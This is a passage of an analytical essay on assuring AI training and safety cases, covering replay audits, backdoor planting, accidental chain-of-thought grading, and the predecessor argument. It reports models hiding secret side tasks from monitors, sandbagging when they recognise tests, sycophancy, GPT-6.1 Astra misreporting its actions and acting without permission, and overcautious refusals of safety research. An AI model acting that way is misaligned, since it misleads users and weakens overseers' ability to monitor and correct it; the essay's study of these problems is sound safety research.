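Recomputing the whole run on one GPU of the same type would take three to four years, based on the speed of the original run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose dividing the work among many independent auditors. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so if auditors confirm every step, they have confirmed the whole run.

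Checking only a sample gives much weaker protection against a small falsification. The run has about 810 stretches of 100 steps between checkpoints. If a tenth of them were false, an auditor who recomputed 30 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if the developer had altered a single batch, an auditor who recomputed 81 stretches would have only a 10% chance of finding it. The other stretches would pass, because the developer would have computed them honestly from the altered weights.

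A complete match shows that the declared data and code produced the published weights. The data could still be harmful, but auditors can now search it knowing nothing is missing. A match also doesn't show how many runs the developer tried and discarded, so the published model may still be the one that happened to turn out best. The Open-1B audit covers only pretraining. To replay reinforcement learning, an auditor would also need the graders that scored the model's answers, and either the answers themselves or a way to regenerate them exactly.

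Hatta thinks it is unrealistic to demand full reproducibility for a model with a trillion weights at 2026 prices, and would accept audits that rebuild only parts of a run. A company with deterministic training on its own machines, as DeepSeek describes, could let an auditor replay steps on those machines. This would avoid most of the slowdown that came from making results match across different makes of chip in Open-1B, but the auditor would have to trust the company's machines.

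### Why approximate replay leaves room for hidden data

An earlier method, proof-of-learning, tried to check training without exact reproducibility. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed it so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it, and so that a company that paid others to do part of its training could check that they had done the work.

The trainer keeps a log of intermediate weights and of the examples used between them. A verifier later picks some entries, repeats the training from one set of weights to the next, and compares the result with the log. Since different hardware rounds differently, the two won't match exactly. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition that every logged step must meet as

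d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε.

Here θᵢ is the logged set of weights, xᵢ is the batch, g is the training step, and d is the distance between two sets of weights. The largest distance the verifier will accept is ε, which in this formula does not refer to random variation between runs.

Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a log would take at least as much computing as honest training, because someone with only the finished weights would have to work backwards through gradient descent. But according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), work published in 2023 found systemic vulnerabilities in the method, and making it both secure and practical for very large models remained an unsolved problem.

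Even a method that met its original goal of preventing cheating wouldn't settle what data a developer had used. Jia and colleagues defined cheating as producing a valid-looking log with less computing than the real training took. This definition doesn't cover a developer who did all the training but left a few examples out of the log, because the omission saved no computing.

Several different checkpoints can also fall within the tolerance, because the distance reduces a very large set of weights to a single number, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains that a dishonest developer can replace the examples in the log with others that give nearly the same update. The developer with the new filter therefore couldn't use such a log to prove that the weapons pages were absent.

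Small deviations can also accumulate. If the verifier accepts a gap of ε at each of T logged steps, someone could push the weights in one direction by up to Tε, even before training enlarges the difference. Donaghy and colleagues are particularly concerned about backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, because an attacker can plant one with only a few examples. Exact replay reduces ε to zero, so a substituted example would escape notice only if it produced exactly the same bits.

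Hatta suggests that developers of very large runs could declare a permitted numerical tolerance where full determinism isn't feasible. This would be enough to find accidental errors larger than the tolerance, but a dishonest developer could exploit it, as with proof-of-learning.

### How OpenAI traced a habit of mentioning goblins

Most developers investigate a behaviour from stored data, without rerunning anything. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how the company investigated a harmless habit. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, and did so more often over several model generations.

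The first figures date from November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for a check of the model's verbal habits to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't alarmed at the time. It gives no starting rate, so it's unclear how common the words had become.

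Mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in other responses. However, its prompt told the model to be playful, which could explain much of the difference without any fault in training.

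OpenAI then had its coding agent, Codex, compare answers saved from reinforcement learning. For the same task, Codex compared answers with and without the creature words and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI also found that mentions rose over the course of training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though training applied this reward only with the prompt.

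According to OpenAI, the reward encouraged the words under one personality and training then spread them. The company also trained models on answers that earlier models had written, so a word that one model overused could enter the next model's training data. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Its investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused words, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

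### What the goblin evidence establishes

The evidence that the reward favoured answers with creature words is fairly strong. OpenAI compared answers to the same task, so differences between tasks can't explain the higher scores. It doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more would favour the words only about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI picked this reward out of several, which weakens the evidence somewhat, though a reward for playful language was a likely cause anyway.

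It is less clear that the words themselves raised the reward. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and may have scored higher for that reason. OpenAI could test this easily by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the saved answers and scoring them again, but it doesn't report doing so. If the reward was for playfulness in general, it might encourage some other verbal habit even after the company had filtered out the creatures.

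The parallel rise fits OpenAI's explanation that the habit spread from the Nerdy personality, but a second reward or a batch of fine-tuning data that favoured creature words everywhere would also raise mentions both with and without the prompt. Measuring the two rates over time can't distinguish these explanations, because every model OpenAI measured was trained with the whole recipe.

A controlled rerun could test whether the Nerdy reward caused creature words to spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI would start two reinforcement learning runs from the same checkpoint, one with the reward and one without it, and count creature words outside that personality. If their use grew only in the run with the reward, the reward caused the spread. The effect appears large and the words are easy to count, so a few seeds for each run would probably be enough. OpenAI doesn't report such an experiment.

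The results after the fixes don't settle the question either. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. This shows the effect of no longer using the prompt, since the weights needn't have changed. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT but still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex to suppress these mentions. The published account contains no results from a model trained after the changes to the reward and data.

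Chance in a single run is unlikely to explain a habit that appeared in several models, but those models weren't independent replicates. If one model uses a word too often by chance and its answers go into the next model's training data, the habit becomes part of the next model's recipe. A developer who reran the new recipe ten times would then find the habit every time, and might attribute it to a change made between the two models when it originally came from chance variation (ε) in the older model's run.

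The Nerdy reward very probably contributed to the habit, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the increase it caused. Its probable contribution was enough to justify removing it, because OpenAI lost little by doing so. A developer who wanted to argue that removing a reward had restored a safety property would need to measure the effect of the removal.

The investigation depended on unusually good records and on someone asking about the right word. The records included saved answers, separate scores from each reward, and conversations labelled by personality. OpenAI notes that the habit didn't show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training measurement, so a developer who relied on those alone would have had no reason to look for it.

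Anthropic describes a stronger method in the *Alignment Risk Update*. One of its models was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance between training datasets, which had led the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Investigators showed that these features caused refusals, then corrected the imbalance without training on any safety-research requests. Changing the wording of a prompt requires no new training, so this part of an explanation usually takes little compute to test. Showing that the datasets created the sensitivity still requires a model trained on different data.

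When several changes ship together, stored data may not be enough to show which one caused an effect. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, since Sengupta's experiments also found that the effects of separate changes don't simply add up. But going back to the old model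 could show only that the update as a whole was responsible. Measuring each change's contribution would have required runs with different combinations of the changes, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any.

### Graders that read the model's reasoning

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed a training fault whose possible effects are much harder to observe than the goblins, which users could see. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs that a model intends to do something harmful. If a reward also depends on the reasoning, training may teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing what it does. Both companies generally try to keep the reasoning away from their reward graders, but both discovered that some graders had received it.

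OpenAI found its cases by building an automatic detector and running it on records of past training. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, commented on a draft of the company's findings and published its own assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes. OpenAI concluded that the fault was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, mainly for two reasons:

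- A grader that could read the reasoning gave much the same scores as one that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't read it and had slightly different instructions.
- A score for how well observers can monitor a model through its reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in this monitorability score. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

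Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. It considers the evidence against a large, easily measured effect moderately strong, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the additional concern the fault would otherwise have caused.

These measurements could still miss effects that are too small or too specific. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree on 3% of answers because of their instructions, the comparison can't detect a further 1% of disagreement caused by reading the reasoning. Large training runs contain so many episodes that even a slight but consistent influence could add up. An equivalence test would need a margin for how much influence is harmless, and Redwood explains that this margin is very hard to set because there is little research on training at such a scale. The amount of reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's models is also a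 commercial secret.

The monitorability score could also miss a narrow change. If a model stopped mentioning one rare kind of troubling thought but otherwise reasoned exactly as before, its average score would barely change. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, Redwood says, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and later models might inherit the change through their training data.

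Retraining GPT-5.4 Instant provides better evidence than comparing checkpoints, presumably because the exposure was the main difference between the two runs. But it compares only two models, so variation between runs could hide a modest effect. It also relies on the same score, so it would miss any change that the score doesn't measure. The result is even weaker evidence about GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which monitoring the reasoning probably matters more.

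OpenAI also directly tested how much training of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to graders than any affected model's training had. Redwood finds the results convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but warns that other properties may change faster. It would like to see similar experiments on whether a model mentions undesirable intentions.

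The strength of the overall evidence depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood considers the case very reasonable if one assumes the missing information would support OpenAI, but not convincing at all if OpenAI might have selected what to publish. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication.

### What is known about Anthropic's models

Anthropic's error affected a larger share of training. The *Alignment Risk Update* reports that it gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood gives the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic's report states it only in its discussion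 of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but it considers some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets plausible. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task and measures how often it completes the task without a monitor noticing. Among transcripts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. The error might have contributed to this rise, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 can't isolate the error's effect because the error affected both models, and the report doesn't describe a run without it.

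Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an earlier error of this kind in Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see the reasoning of Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to prevent this. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It also notes that Anthropic's safety claims relied little on monitoring the reasoning, and that the company probably took more care over the measures it did rely on. OpenAI later found the same problem in a scan of its own records, although Redwood's article had praised it for apparently avoiding the problem.

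A simple check would probably have found the larger error. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes contain the fault, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 99.98%. Reading them would have taken a few hours, though the reader would have needed to know what to look for. If a fault were in only 0.01% of episodes, 100 examples would have a 1% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 examples. Software would have to search that many. Redwood also suggests paying special attention to the end of training, where a small number of episodes may have more influence.

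Redwood also proposes a direct test of whether a reward depends on the reasoning. The developer takes a saved episode, changes only the reasoning text and scores it again. A change in the score larger than the grader's usual variation means the reasoning affects the reward, whatever the settings specify. The test requires no retraining, so a developer can run it long after training, as long as the episodes and the original grader are on file.

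## The predecessor argument, premise by premise

Premise 1 of the predecessor argument is that the earlier model was soundly assured. The other three premises concern the step from that model to the next one. Premise 2 is that the list of recipe differences is complete, premise 3 is that those differences do not move the property beyond the stated margin, and premise 4 is that chance does not do so either. The simplest way to test these three premises is to assume that the earlier safety case is right.

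This assumption is not always justified for real safety cases. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low catastrophic risk through automating research. METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

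A safety case can also weaken after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as low. The company had previously rated it very low, but became less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Any later safety case that relied on the old rating has to change too.

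### Retraining the assured model with nothing changed

Suppose the developer trains the assured model again from its own recipe and lets only chance vary. The list of differences is empty, so premise 2 holds. The recipe-level effect is exactly zero, so premise 3 holds as well. All that remains is

p(rerun) − p(old) = ε(rerun) − ε(old).

If the old safety case would not cover the rerun, premise 4 is false. The argument then also fails for a model with a real change, because that model differs from its predecessor through random variation between training runs as well as through the effect of the change.

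A change could make the new model safe even though the rerun might not be. Extra safety training, for example, might raise the average refusal rate or make separate runs more alike. But the developer would then be arguing that the new recipe is better, which takes evidence about the new recipe. The similarity of the two models would no longer support the conclusion.

Whether the old case covers the rerun depends on the property. The assured model refused 98% of the harmful requests, and the safety case requires 96%. If the developer knows nothing else about the recipe's average, the best guess for the rerun is also 98%, with a standard deviation of √2 σ. The rerun has a 95% chance of reaching 96% only if

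1.645 × √2 σ ≤ 2,

which means that σ must be below about 0.86 points. With the σ of 2 points assumed earlier, the rerun would fall short about 24% of the time. The odds are worse if the developer chose the assured model as the best of several runs. An average refusal rate can therefore carry over to a rerun, but only if the developer has measured σ and the old model passed comfortably.

Claims about what a model cannot do are probably the safest to carry over. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of an AI system into four categories: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or people can defer to credible AI advisers. Average scores on large capability tests usually differ little between runs, so an inability argument should still hold after a rerun if the model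 scores far below the dangerous level. A trustworthiness argument depends on the model's dispositions, and researchers know much less about how those vary between runs.

Particular failures don't always carry over from one training run to another. In the jailbreak experiments, only about 61% of one model's reliable failures recurred in a model from a separate run on the same data. A list of known weaknesses, or a filter that blocks exactly those prompts, is therefore specific to one set of weights, and the developer would have to search the rerun for weaknesses again.

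For a rare disposition, such as a tendency to sabotage work when nobody is watching, one good model is very weak evidence about the next. If a fraction q of a recipe's runs produce bad models, the chance that n runs are all good is (1 − q)ⁿ. At the usual 5% significance level, a single good run is compatible with a recipe that produces bad models up to 95% of the time. Ten good runs lower that limit to 26%, and 59 lower it to below 5%. 95% is an unlikely figure, but the reasons for doubting it come from knowledge of how training works or from experience with other models, and the assured model's own test results add little.

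### Whether the list of differences can be complete

Nobody can confirm premise 2 by reading the list, because the list doesn't show what was left out. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep models' reasoning away from most reward graders, but both later found training episodes in which graders had received it. A list compiled from the intended recipe would have omitted this exposure.

The developer can reply that the list needs to include only differences large enough to matter. Software can compare the files, settings and library versions of two runs, and the developer can treat any small changes it misses as chance. If the developer estimates σ from replicate runs spread over several months, on whatever machines and software the team was using at the time, σ will include the effects of small changes that nobody recorded. This works for changes that happen often, but a rare, large fault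 may be absent from every replicate and present in the new model, so the developer still has to look for such faults directly.

Data from older models makes the list longer. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines recommend that developers make every later use of a misaligned model easy to trace, including the data it generated and the answers it scored, so that they can undo its influence if necessary. Such records are fairly new. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) listed an unalterable audit trail for fine-tuning data among measures it might adopt. The trail would verify that the training data was the version people had inspected.

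### Whether a small change has a small effect

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The same Anthropic report says that "alignment is very sensitive to the details of finetuning". Developers still tend to accept premise 3 because the edit looks minor.

The report also compares a real model with its successor. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 differed moderately from Claude Sonnet 3.7, but little enough to rule out dramatic changes in capability or style of reasoning. It tested both on SHADE-Arena, its test of secret side tasks.

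| Condition | Sonnet 3.7's success rate (%) | Opus 4's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can read the model's reasoning | 11 | 0 |
| The model has a hidden scratchpad | 16 | 26 |
| The model has neither | 11 | 17 |

The gap in every row would have exceeded an equivalence margin of five points, if Anthropic had set one. The direction of the gap also depended on the condition, because Opus 4 was better at covert sabotage in general but kept mentioning the side task in its reasoning. These are single models, so part of each gap may be luck. Anthropic's safety argument relied on Opus 4's own rates being low, so it didn't need the two models to match.

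A margin can also apply to the wrong quantity, such as the failure rate instead of the expected harm. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as possibly its most aligned model so far and also the one whose failures are most dangerous. A more capable model gets more important work and less supervision. If it fails half as often as its predecessor but each failure does three times the damage, the expected harm is 1.5 times as great. The developer in the example could find that the refusal rate stayed at 98% while the answers in the other 2% of cases became far more useful to an attacker.

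Still, a developer can establish limits on the effects of some changes without retraining anything. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic has to assess only the safeguards. The February argument about Opus 4.6 "or a less capable" model relies on another kind of limit. If a danger requires a certain level of ability, a weaker model with the same access should be safer, whatever changed in its training. This reasoning suits the risk that a model helps to design a weapon, but not risks that depend on a model's willingness, because a weaker model may be more willing to deceive its users than a stronger one.

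### Whether past models can limit the role of chance

Premise 4 needs an estimate of σ, and developers rarely train their largest models twice. They do, however, train many related models. If the effects of recipe changes are independent of luck, and σ is about the same for each recipe, the gaps D between successive models have a variance of

Var(D) = Var(Δ) + 2σ².

The variance of the recipe effects can't be negative, so the gaps set an upper limit on σ. If the gaps in refusal rate between successive models have a standard deviation of one point, σ is at most about 0.7 points. The developer can calculate this limit from existing test results. The limit is rough when there are few models, but it is the best answer to the complaint that nobody can afford replicate runs.

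The calculation goes wrong if it includes only released models, because developers hold back bad ones. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on how the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. A series of released GPT-6 models would omit this result, which shows how much worse a model can be than its predecessor.

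Developers also adjust training until a score reaches its target, which makes successive models look more alike than separate runs would. A fair estimate of σ therefore has to include the rejected candidates and the scores each model had before developers corrected it.

### Continuing from the earlier model's weights

So far, the new model has been one that the developer trains from scratch. If the developer instead continues training from the assured model's weights w, the gap becomes

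p(new) − p(old) = A(w) + ν,

where A(w) is the average effect of the added training on those particular weights, and ν is the luck of the added stage. The luck of the original run is in both models, so it cancels.

This makes premise 4 easier to support. Some of the assured model's 98% may be due to luck, but the new model starts with the same luck instead of drawing again. The developer can also estimate the spread of ν by repeating only the added stage. Premise 2 is easier to support too, because the list has to cover only that stage. Both models share any faults in the original run, including those nobody recorded.

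Premise 3 doesn't become easier to support, because further training is meant to change behaviour. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made models more harmful. The assured model may also not have been at a stable point. Anthropic says that Opus 4's alignment was still improving rapidly when training ended, so somewhat more or less training might have given noticeably different results.

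Premise 1 matters more, because any hidden flaw in the old weights is also there when the new training starts. If training starts from scratch instead, the flaw may disappear or a new one may appear.

Anthropic's 2025 report exempts continued training from a fresh assessment only if it is a "patch" that uses less than 5% of the fine-tuning compute of a previously evaluated model and that the company doesn't expect to change alignment. Requiring the starting model to have been evaluated is sensible, because small changes can add up. If each of ten successive patches lowers refusals by one point, every step is within a one-point margin, but the last model is ten points worse than the first. The developer should therefore compare each new model with the one it originally assured as well as with the immediate predecessor.

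Larger modifications get their own tests. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has separate alignment assessments for a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and for Claude Gov, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Many releases probably fall between the two cases, combining an old pretrained model with new reinforcement learning. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra in this way. Such models share the chance effects of pretraining, but each has its own from the later stages, where developers do most of the work on honesty and asking permission.

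### What safety-case research says about updates

Researchers have written more about how to construct a safety case than about how to update one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) leaves the question of when and how developers should update a case after deployment to further technical and policy research. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise work on alignment safety cases for neglecting how other industries use safety cases throughout a system's life.

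*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addresses change more directly. It considers a system that learns honesty through a debate game and keeps training during deployment, so its weights keep changing. One of the sketch's four main claims is that the system won't become significantly less honest during deployment. A developer who could prove this would have a safety case for a series of models, but the sketch depends on solving open research problems.

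Rules can also set dates and triggers for a review. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if later training changes a model's capabilities.

Anthropic's 2025 report has an unusually detailed list of triggers. It sets out the claims that its argument depends on, with an example for each of something that would call the claim into doubt. These include:

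- a newly fine-tuned model in wide use, even inside the company
- an improvement in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 rate
- five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the previous covered model had
- a new method that at least halves a model's failure rate on a test of sabotage skills
- a use with serious risks where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does.

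Most of these triggers depend on what a model can do, how much training it had or who is watching it, and don't require the developer to explain a change in behaviour. The exception applies when a model's skill at risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning and then declines "without a clear explanation". Anthropic then expects to investigate whether the model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The developer has to attribute the decline to a cause in this case because the score may be misleading.

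### What developers infer from earlier models

Anthropic applied these conditions to three newer models and decided that the report on Opus 4 also covered Claude Opus 4.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. It ran an automated audit, a set of misalignment tests and SHADE-Arena on Opus 4.1. Anthropic reasoned that because it had built Opus 4.1 in a way that should keep its behaviour similar to Opus 4's, a "lightweight assessment" was enough to understand the new model with "roughly the same level of confidence" as Opus 4.

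This is close to the predecessor argument, except that similarity only justifies running fewer tests, not skipping them altogether. Anthropic didn't publish the list of differences and redacted some details of the comparison, so outsiders can't judge premise 2. The report didn't cover two models because they were more likely to recognise tests and, in Sonnet 4.5's case, also more capable. Both reasons are measured properties of the new models, so Anthropic didn't need to know which training change had caused them.

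According to thezvi's summary in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 with two other models. It found no substantial difference from Opus 4.6 on the main dimensions of risk, and it found Opus 4.7 weaker on biology than Claude Mythos, which it had already judged acceptable. Both conclusions depend on comparing new test results for Opus 4.7 with older results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes two kinds of inference. On chemical and biological weapons, it reports that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below a higher danger level. This applies the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1 to new test results. On alignment, the summary states that "our overall assessment remains that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low", and refers to the August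 risk report. That report covers models that existed by July 15, two months before Opus 5.5 came out. The stated reason therefore applies a conclusion about earlier models to a later one without mentioning what had changed in training.

The card's results on harmful requests show why such a step needs care. Opus 5.5 was broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5 overall, but in longer conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A claim that the two models were equivalent on average would have been roughly right but would have hidden these differences.

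Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, combines several kinds of evidence. Its claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" has four supports:

| Evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
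| The specific training of the covered models | Somewhat unlikely |
| A fresh alignment assessment | Unlikely |

The combination can be stronger than any one of its parts, but only if the parts fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. Both miss it 4% of the time if their misses are independent, but 20% of the time if the same skill at concealment defeats both. Experience with earlier models and a fresh assessment are both vulnerable to good concealment, so the developer shouldn't treat them as independent. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, which would weaken the evidence from earlier models in particular.

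Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 has the same basic structure, combining experience with earlier models and a fresh assessment. Outside reviewers have had limited ability to check such arguments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of the August argument as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal version of that report.

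OpenAI also relies mainly on fresh testing. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates models and safeguards at each stage, from research to public release, and requires a safety review before a model advances. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra by testing the model and comparing the results with its predecessor's. Neither company's published reasoning about these models relies on replicate runs that would isolate the effect of one change.

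### Whether attribution is required

The case for requiring attribution is that a test covers only the situations in it, while an explanation may cover others. If the developer knows that refusals fell because the filter removed pages explaining why certain materials are dangerous, it can predict failures on related subjects that the 1,000 requests don't cover. It can then test those subjects or restore the pages. Attribution is also necessary for repair. OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra without knowing why the model had become less honest, but to avoid the same fault in the next run, it has to find the cause or remove it by chance. Its guidelines therefore include root-cause analysis of misalignment incidents.

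To attribute a difference to a change in general, rather than in one pair of runs, the developer needs good records and enough runs to estimate a recipe-level effect. But even a perfect estimate doesn't show whether a particular model is safe. A recipe can produce an unsafe model by chance even if the filter it includes has no effect on average. Conversely, a developer may have excellent evidence that a model refuses 99% of requests without knowing which change improved it. Waiting for an explanation before accepting that evidence would add expense without making the model safer.

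### Whether testing the new model is enough

Those who think attribution is unnecessary can point out that a test of the new model measures its actual property, which combines the effects of the recipe and luck. This advantage is decisive for a refusal rate, because the developer who measures 95% refusals knows that the model fails the 96% requirement, or very probably does, whatever the reason.

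Direct testing needs enough cases and a valid test. If a model fails in none of 3,000 independent requests, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000. Showing a limit of one in a million would take about three million requests without a failure, and they must resemble the requests the model will receive in use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model working on long tasks inside the company had failed in ways that its existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. The company then replayed some of those situations with a new monitor, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. Such replays are a good test for known failures, but they can only be run after someone has observed those failures.

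The more serious difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found models changing their behaviour in some scenarios after recognising an evaluation. The company thinks models may do this more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model could sandbag to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. More requests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would behave well on all of them.

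Developers therefore need a reason to trust the test, and part of that reason often comes from earlier models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Sonnet 3.7 behaved much the same before and after release, which is evidence that it hadn't been pretending during tests. The company took this as some hope that the similarly trained Opus 4 wasn't pretending either. It also used Sonnet 3.7 to conduct or score some of the tests, and trusted it to do so partly because of its record in real use. Direct testing avoids using the predecessor argument to show how the model behaves, but still partly depends on it to show that the test is valid. This dependence weakens the case for relying on direct testing most when a model is much better than its predecessors at noticing tests. Anthropic gave this difference as one reason for not extending the Opus 4 report to Sonnet 4.5.

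### Whether assurance should attach to the recipe

Another approach is to assess the recipe and the range of models it produces, treating each model as a sample. This accounts for luck explicitly, because the safety case would state how often the recipe gives an unacceptable result. It is also the only approach available before training, when there is no model to test. OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety case before reinforcement learning begins. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only that training, not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", so it isn't claiming to have met the standard.

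The company had already done something similar in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is sensible preparation, but smaller runs may miss a behaviour that appears only at full size.

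Ideally, a recipe-level case would explain why the training method produces the desired property. The debate sketch tries to do this by claiming that good performance in the debate game implies a mostly honest system. If that were true of every system trained this way, luck would matter much less, because a developer could check each model's performance in the game. Without such an explanation, the evidence has to come from many runs, but developers usually change the recipe again before anyone could afford to repeat it.

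One way to understand Anthropic's argument from experience is that it counts earlier models from related recipes as an approximate sample. Even if ten good models all came from one recipe and the tests were perfect, the bad-run rate could still be as high as 26%, so "unlikely" is about the strongest word that such experience alone can justify.

Imperfect tests weaken the evidence much further. Suppose the tests detect a bad model with probability d. The chance that n models all pass is then

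(1 − qd)ⁿ.

If the tests detect half of all bad models, ten passes are compatible with a bad-run rate of 52%. If they detect only a quarter, ten models would all pass about 6% of the time even if every one were bad. For dispositions that tests may miss, improving the detection rate d therefore helps more than adding runs. Researchers can estimate d by deliberately training models with hidden flaws and checking how many the auditors find, as Anthropic did in small trials for its 2025 report. The estimate applies to flaws that researchers know how to create, and a flaw that arises by accident in a more capable model may be harder to find.
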